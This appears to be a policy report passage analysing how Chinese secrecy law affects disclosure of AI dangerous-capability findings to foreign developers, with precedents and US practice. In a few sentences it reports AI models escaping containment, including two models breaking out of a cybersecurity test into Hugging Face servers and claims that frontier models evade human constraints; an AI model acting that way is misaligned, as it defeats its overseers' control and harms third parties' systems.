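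Once the company has approval to share the finding, warning the foreign developer directly is the quickest way to get the model repaired. The conclusion alone would tell the developer where to start looking, but it needs the prompts to confirm that its repair works. Confidentiality agreements are routine for companies, but this one could conflict with any duty the developer has to report serious dangers to its own regulator. Chinese officials may also hesitate to help a competitor, although the weakness in its model could help someone attack people anywhere, including in China.

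The Article 32 procedure is designed for a recipient who can sign an agreement. A presentation to 20 delegations at a multilateral meeting might need 20 agreements, and if one delegation refused to sign, the presenter would have to exclude it or leave out the secret material. If the meeting took place in China, Article 45 of the Implementing Regulations would require the host to set a secrecy level, limit and check the participants, and use approved premises and equipment. A foreign venue is unlikely to meet Chinese standards. The company's delegate could probably present only the unclassified part of the finding there, and would need permission to travel if the company had classified the delegate's post.

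The company could not realistically publish a secret finding in a journal under Article 32, because the readers cannot all sign confidentiality agreements. Officials would have to declassify the finding and then approve publication. Until then, the company could not submit the paper, since a foreign editor and reviewers would see the manuscript. Publication makes more sense later, after both developers have repaired their models.

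In all four cases the company can apply but cannot force anyone to answer. It may be able to protect other Chinese developers sooner, because Article 39 of the 2025 Designation Provisions allows the body that designated a secret to give access to another institution that needs it for its work. The prompts could therefore reach developers in Beijing while the company was still waiting for an answer to its request to warn a developer in London.

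### Whether a sanitised summary avoids the problem

To save time, the company might send the foreign developer a one-paragraph summary that leaves out the prompts, scores and dangerous output. This would remove most of the hazard, but the summary might still be secret. Under the rules on derivative designation, a summary of a secret report is normally secret too, however few details it contains.

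Much depends on what the officials designated. If they classified the whole finding, the statement that the model gives dangerous help summarizes classified material. If they marked only the prompts and the output as secret points, the company has a good argument that a separate document with just the conclusion is unclassified, because it does not draw on anything secret.

A vague warning would not solve the problem either. If the company wrote only that the foreign developer should repeat its weapons tests before the next release, a perceptive reader would infer that the Chinese testers had found something, and perhaps in which field. An official could call the message a disguised summary of the finding. The company could reply that it was general safety advice, but that would be hard to believe if the message arrived the day after the designation. The case of Hu, the publicity officer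 who thought a news item no longer contained anything sensitive, shows the danger of relying on one's own editing.

The best time to prepare a shareable version is before the decision. When the company proposes a level of secrecy, it can also propose specific secret points and attach a short warning that leaves them out. It can then ask the secrecy department to confirm in writing that the warning is not secret. The rules neither require nor prohibit such a confirmation, and it fits the principle that officials should classify as little as possible. The company should not send the warning while it waits, because temporary protection covers the whole matter until officials decide.

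If officials have already classified the whole report, the company can ask the designating body to narrow the decision or declassify the conclusion separately. Either request would probably be easier to grant than a request to send the full report abroad. The company would still have to check the other laws that restrict unclassified information.

### What the US-China channel could carry

Governments may be able to send some warnings themselves. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the arrangement in nearly the same words, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*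 (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises.

The announcement left unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel and what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A week later, the United States was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system, as Brown reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). On 17 November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. No known later statement has settled these points.

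A capability finding, such as testers discovering that an unreleased model could help with a weapon, may not count as an incident because nothing has happened yet. This differs from a model escaping a test environment and attacking a company, which the other government may need to know about at once. The two governments could still use the channel for capability findings if they defined incidents to include serious dangers discovered in testing.

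The dialogue looks like a better place to share routine findings. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Chinese officials could explain how a laboratory organises an uplift trial without revealing the results for any Chinese model.

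Neither government's announcement created an exception to Chinese secrecy law. A ministry that wanted to send a designated finding through the channel would still need approval, and the American side would presumably have to promise confidentiality. The procedure could be fast, because the officials running the channel would have direct access to the departments that approve transfers. A private company has no such access, and no known rule lets it send an alert through the channel on its own.

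The two governments could avoid much of the delay by agreeing on a standard alert in advance. It might give the type of danger, the kinds of model affected, the urgency and a contact for technical questions, but leave out prompts, scores and dangerous output. China could decide beforehand that such information is not secret, or give standing approval for sending it. Article 32 does not mention standing approvals, so officials might prefer to write a specific rule. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the American Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular contact would let officials find out which alerts they can send while there is still time to change the rules.

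Secrecy could also slow a warning sent to China. If the United States told China about a dangerous ability on condition of confidentiality, the warning could become a Chinese state secret, since the law covers matters that China has promised a foreign party to protect. Chinese officials would then have to authorize any Chinese developer with a similar model to read the warning before sharing it with them. The American conditions would need to permit this, or the warning might not get past the ministry that received it.

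## The case for and against keeping such findings secret

Officials have considerable freedom to decide which parts of a finding to classify, so they need some idea of when secrecy makes people safer. The case for secrecy is strongest for test materials and dangerous output, and the case for openness for the conclusion. The two conflict over the scores and the test method, which outsiders need to check a result.

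### Why a finding might be worth hiding

The case for secrecy starts from the premise that an attacker can learn what works from some findings. People trying to make a weapon or break into a network waste much of their effort on approaches that fail, and the results of a careful test can show them which ones to avoid. This risk applies to stage-by-stage scores, expert corrections and the dangerous output, but hardly at all to a bare statement that the model gives dangerous help.

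Publication also can't be undone, whereas a laboratory that withholds a finding can still publish it later. That is a good reason to withhold every part of a finding, even the conclusion, when nobody is sure how hazardous the finding is. But it justifies only a delay while experts assess the hazard, not ten years of secrecy. Silence can also do permanent harm, if somebody carries out an attack that a warning would have prevented.

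The remaining premise is that a rival could exploit a known weakness. If Chinese hospitals and ministries run a model whose safeguards fail against certain prompts, a foreign intelligence service could use those prompts against them. This justifies keeping the prompts and the model's output secret, but it justifies withholding the conclusion that the safeguards fail only if naming the model would be enough to help a rival find such prompts. The premise mostly stops applying once users have installed a fix.

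Even if all this is true, secrecy is justified only if it keeps the information from people who would misuse it and if that protection is worth more than the warnings secrecy prevents. Most of the disagreement is about these two conditions.

### What secrecy costs

One argument for publishing is that secrecy does not remove a danger from the copies of a model that other people run. Zhou Li, in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026), an essay on a Shanghai news platform, notes that the developers of three leading Chinese models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, have published the full weights. Any dangerous ability in one of these models is therefore in every installed copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The people who run them could add filters or watch for misuse, but only if they know what to look for. This argument is strong for publishing the conclusion and scores that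 others can reproduce. It is weaker for publishing a set of prompts that took experts months to find, because people with access to the model would still have to find those prompts themselves.

Outsiders cannot check a secret result for errors. The trial may have had too few volunteers, or the harmless task used in place of the dangerous one may have been much easier. A false alarm can lead to needless restrictions, but a false reassurance is worse because nobody tests for the danger again.

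Some results are much easier to check than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explained that anyone can verify a complete attack on a code by running the program to see whether it recovers the keys. An attack that only speeds up part of the work is harder to verify. Even a computer-checked proof may need human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. A finding about AI help with weapons is harder still to verify, because the only real check is to repeat the trial. Officials could catch many errors by letting a few trusted reviewers see the secret material, but foreign readers would then have to trust those reviewers.

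Finally, a warning can protect only the people who receive it. Human Rights in China made a similar argument in 2007 about secrecy over disease outbreaks and disaster casualties, which it said obstructed the international response and could lead to deaths. The Chinese government rejected the criticism, according to JURIST's *China state secrets system ‘undermining rule of law’* (2007). Some recipients need little detail to act on a warning. A company that sells synthetic DNA, unlike a developer repairing a safeguard, may need to know only which kinds of order to examine more carefully.

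The table shows how far each argument reaches.

| Argument | Conclusion | Scores | Method and materials | Dangerous output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For secrecy:** it tells an attacker what works | Hardly | If given stage by stage | If hazardous | Fully |
| **For secrecy:** publication cannot be undone | Supports a short delay | Supports a short delay | Supports a longer delay | Supports lasting secrecy |
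| **For secrecy:** a rival could exploit the weakness | If it identifies a model in sensitive use | If they expose weak defences | Strongly, until repair | Strongly |
| **For openness:** others run the same or similar models | Strongly | Strongly if reproducible | Weakly | Weakly |
| **For openness:** outsiders cannot check a secret result | Only with the evidence behind it | Strongly | Strongly | Rarely |
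| **For openness:** a warning protects only those who hear it | Strongly | Partly | For those who must make the repair | Rarely |

### The soil pollution survey

China has already had to decide whether to publish alarming information about risks to its own people. In late January 2013, Beijing lawyer Dong Zhengwei asked the environment ministry for the methods and results of a national survey of soil pollution, according to Dialogue Earth's *Why should soil pollution data be kept a “state secret”?* (2013). The ministry refused to release the results because they were a state secret. It did answer some of Dong's other questions, according to *Soil Contamination Data Remains a State Secret* (2013) by the CECC, a US government commission that monitors China. The CECC dates the reply to 20 February, while China Daily's *Ministry refuses to release soil pollution info* (2013) dates it to 24 February.

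The refusal caused a public outcry, according to Caixin's *Is Data on Land Pollution Really a National Secret?* (2013). Dong told AFP that he had appealed (*China lawyer appeals 'state secret' pollution claim*, 2013), and he also sent the ministry a second request. China Daily's *Soil pollution data remains secret* (2013) reported that on 9 May the ministry confirmed it would not release the data for the time being. The same month, news that inspectors in Guangzhou had found too much cadmium in rice connected soil pollution to the food people were eating.

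On 17 April 2014 the environment and land ministries published a summary of the survey, *全国土壤污染状况调查公报* (2014). (Scientific American's *Soil Pollution in China Still a State Secret* dates it 17 March, but the summary and an official notice, gov.cn's *MEP and MLR announce the report on national general survey* (2014), both give April.) The survey ran from April 2005 to December 2013 and covered about 6.3 million square kilometres. Pollution exceeded the limits at 16.1% of sampling points but was heavy at only 1.1%. Cadmium alone exceeded its limit at 7.0%. On arable land, 19.4% of points exceeded the limits, according to CWR's *First Nationwide Soil Pollution Survey Published* (2014). These are shares of sampling points, not of land area, so the common claim that a fifth of China's farmland is polluted goes slightly beyond the data.

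It is less clear who decided to end the secrecy. The environment ministry had promised to publish once the State Council approved, which suggests that the decision came from above the two ministries. No known public document records the approval or a formal declassification. Public pressure came before the release but may not have caused it, because the ministries also finished the survey in those months.

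Much of the survey was not released. The summary named broad, seriously polluted regions, such as the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas, but did not give results for individual sites. A farmer could learn that nearly a fifth of arable sampling points had failed, but not whether any were nearby. CWR also reported warnings from experts and officials that the figures might be too low, and outsiders without the site data had no good way to check.

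Releasing the soil summary was similar to publishing a capability finding's conclusion and headline scores while withholding the rest. The reasons for secrecy are less alike, because a map of polluted fields gives a weapon-maker little help. The soil case shows that officials may release an embarrassing summary, but it doesn't show that they would release information an attacker could use. Publication also came almost 14 months after the refusal, which would be a very long wait for a warning about an AI model.

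### Death tolls from natural disasters

In the other precedent, the national secrecy department and the civil affairs ministry jointly declassified a whole category of information: death tolls from natural disasters and related materials. The change took effect in August 2005, and they announced it on 12 September, according to China Daily's *Natural disaster toll no longer state secret* (2005). They made the change by annulling the relevant provisions in the secrecy rules for civil affairs, according to CECC's *Chinese Government Declassifies Information on Fatalities From Natural Disasters* (2005). On 22 September an official put the year's toll so far at 1,629, according to Business Recorder's *China reveals once-secret natural disaster toll* (2005).

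The secrecy department's spokesman, Shen Yongshe, said that openness would help disaster relief, respect the public's right to know and bring China into line with international practice. A commentary on Xinhua's website, which CECC quotes, said that the Party had once feared that disclosing death tolls would damage its image or cause unrest, and that the government had waited three years to release the toll of about 240,000 from the 1976 Tangshan earthquake. It credited the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, with pushing the government towards openness.

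Officials also faced more recent pressure. History News Network's *China takes disasters off state secrets list*, an extract from The New York Times, mentions accusations that summer that officials had given a false death toll for a flood in Heilongjiang that killed many schoolchildren. SARS and the flood may plausibly have influenced the decision, but neither is a proven cause. Fox News' *China natural disasters no longer secret* noted at the time that nobody knew what had prompted it.

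The change was smaller than it sounded because the new rule partly legalised existing practice. The civil affairs ministry had already been publishing annual totals and the tolls of major disasters for several years. The rule did not cover industrial accidents such as mine collapses, according to The Week's *Fewer secrets*. The secrecy department did not define a natural disaster, so a flood after a dam failure might or might not have counted. In 2006 Reuters, in *China’s 2005 natural disaster death toll almost 2,500*, reported that the government still withheld details of earlier disasters. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, pointed out that people who tried to obtain such information without permission could still go to prison.

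In this precedent, officials justified openness by accepting that secrecy was hindering rescue work, and an AI developer could similarly argue that secrecy hinders repairing models. Officials also removed the information from a secrecy list in advance, so nobody had to seek declassification after each flood. The ministries responsible for AI could do the same for bare warnings about dangerous capabilities. However, a death toll describes harm that has already happened, whereas a capability finding might help someone cause new harm. In both precedents, the people who most needed the information were also Chinese. Foreign developers who need a warning about an AI model cannot count on the same domestic pressure for disclosure.

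### What the Party press already prints

An authoritative Chinese outlet can now print serious warnings about AI in general. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay under the name Qing Yuan. Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay also described automated attacks in 2026 on water and electricity systems in several cities around the world. The journal's website repeated these passages on 27 November in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so they are unlikely to have been an editorial mistake.

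Qing also argued against closed information on practical grounds. Countries have no common standards for reporting and disclosing flaws, Qing said, and when flaws in widely used open-source models hurt companies in dozens of countries in 2026, isolated information and conflicting rules delayed the response. Qing did not name the models or the companies.

The essay is good evidence that officials do not treat the whole subject of catastrophic AI risk as secret. It does not show much about how they treat capability findings, because it contains no test results and does not identify a dangerous Chinese model. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), which appeared on *Qiushi*'s website in July 2026, did discuss a specific case, but the models were American. It described how two OpenAI models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

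Specific results for Chinese models are published when they are flattering. Zhou reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on part of CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, and beat models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The same score could support a warning about cyber offence, but Zhou presented it as a success for Chinese technology. A laboratory that wanted to publish a worrying score could cite such examples, although an official might be more wary of a score described as a danger.

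### American practice

American law is stricter than Chinese law about one kind of dangerous knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons is automatically Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. Read literally, the Act means that if an AI model wrote a workable bomb design, its developer's server would hold classified information. It is disputed whether the government can enforce the rule against people who work out a design themselves. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

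Outside the nuclear field, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 limits classification to information that the US government owns, produces or controls. A private company's finding about biological weapons does not meet that test just because it is dangerous. In China, a private company may have to apply to have its own result designated as secret.

The nuclear rules make it hard for a private company to test its own model, because its staff may not know the right answers and could not freely discuss them if they did. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has therefore run its own tests on Anthropic's models since 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the agency had given it a list of warning signs, at a classification level that let the company's engineers use them, and that the two had then built a filter to detect dangerous conversations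 about nuclear weapons. No detailed test results are known to be public. The public gets a safer product but has to trust the agency and the company about how dangerous the model was without the filter.

In a more recent American case, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They published the conclusion and the remedy, which is to move to newer encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms.

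Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer. Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid but also declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The public therefore has only an outline of the discovery, and no public account mentions a briefing for China, which uses much of the same cryptography.

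This arrangement worked reasonably well because users could act without knowing the details. A bank can replace its encryption without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old version. Many findings about weapons have no such ready fix. A foreign developer told only that some model helps with a biological weapon would still have to find out whether its own model did too, and why.

The outline also caused confusion. On 2 December the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). The same day, it joined two other agencies in stating that there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The two descriptions are compatible, but Caputo, Pantazi and Kay found in *The world is not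 ending* (2026) that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Rumours spread and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. The companies issued their joint statement partly to calm people down.

Anthropic did not keep all its findings on this subject secret. In July 2026 it had published two other AI-discovered attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme and the other on a weakened version of a common cipher, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Neither affected any system in use. The difference in treatment fits the premise that secrecy is most useful when a rival could exploit a weakness immediately.

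### Giving different readers different parts

Tiered disclosure means giving each group of readers only the parts of a finding that it needs. For an AI finding, the public might get only an alert without details. Testing institutes might also get the scores and the test design, and a developer with a vulnerable model might get the prompts. The dangerous output would normally stay with the laboratory that produced it.

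No known Chinese proposal sets out such tiers for capability findings, but some Chinese documents contain parts of the idea. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 calls for a system for sharing information about AI risks and threats, but doesn't specify who should receive which details. Qing suggests that countries build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. This is politically realistic, but it leaves the most dangerous findings until last, and a dangerous model may appear before countries have built that trust.

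China's secrecy rules also classify some information by its level of detail. The surveying catalogue classifies the parameters for converting between national and local map coordinates if they are accurate to better than 10 centimetres, and gravity data above a stated resolution. An AI catalogue could similarly leave an overall score unclassified but classify a breakdown by stage. But detail is a poorer measure of danger in AI than in maps. One short prompt can be more hazardous than a thousand pages of scores, and a threshold that suits this year's models could be useless for next year's. The public version of the surveying catalogue also omits some entries, so readers cannot see everything it covers.

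Foreign proposals are more detailed about who should receive what information. In 2024 researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed that developers report dangerous capabilities to a coordinator in the US government, which would pass the information to those able to defend against them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of American AI developers, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. Both schemes are meant to get warnings to more people than the laboratory's own government, but neither was designed to include Chinese developers. A Chinese laboratory would also find it very hard to get permission to report to a coordinator in Washington.

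A tier for trusted readers is of little use unless somebody has chosen the readers and arranged a secure way to reach them in advance. For example, after two research teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended in December 2011 that they publish their conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Health officials and scientists with a good reason to see the details would receive them separately, but governments had no ready way to choose those people or send them the material securely. In March 2012 the board supported publication of revised papers, and both appeared in full within months.

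Tiered access also cannot remove the conflict between secrecy and verification. If only a few approved institutes see the scores and the method, everyone else has to take their word for the conclusion. Trust may be enough between allies such as the United States and Britain, but it is harder between China and the United States, where each side might suspect the other of exaggerating a danger to slow a competitor or understating one to protect its own models. A joint test on a harmless task would let both sides check each other's methods without exchanging a dangerous result, but it would not prove that either had been honest about the findings it kept secret.
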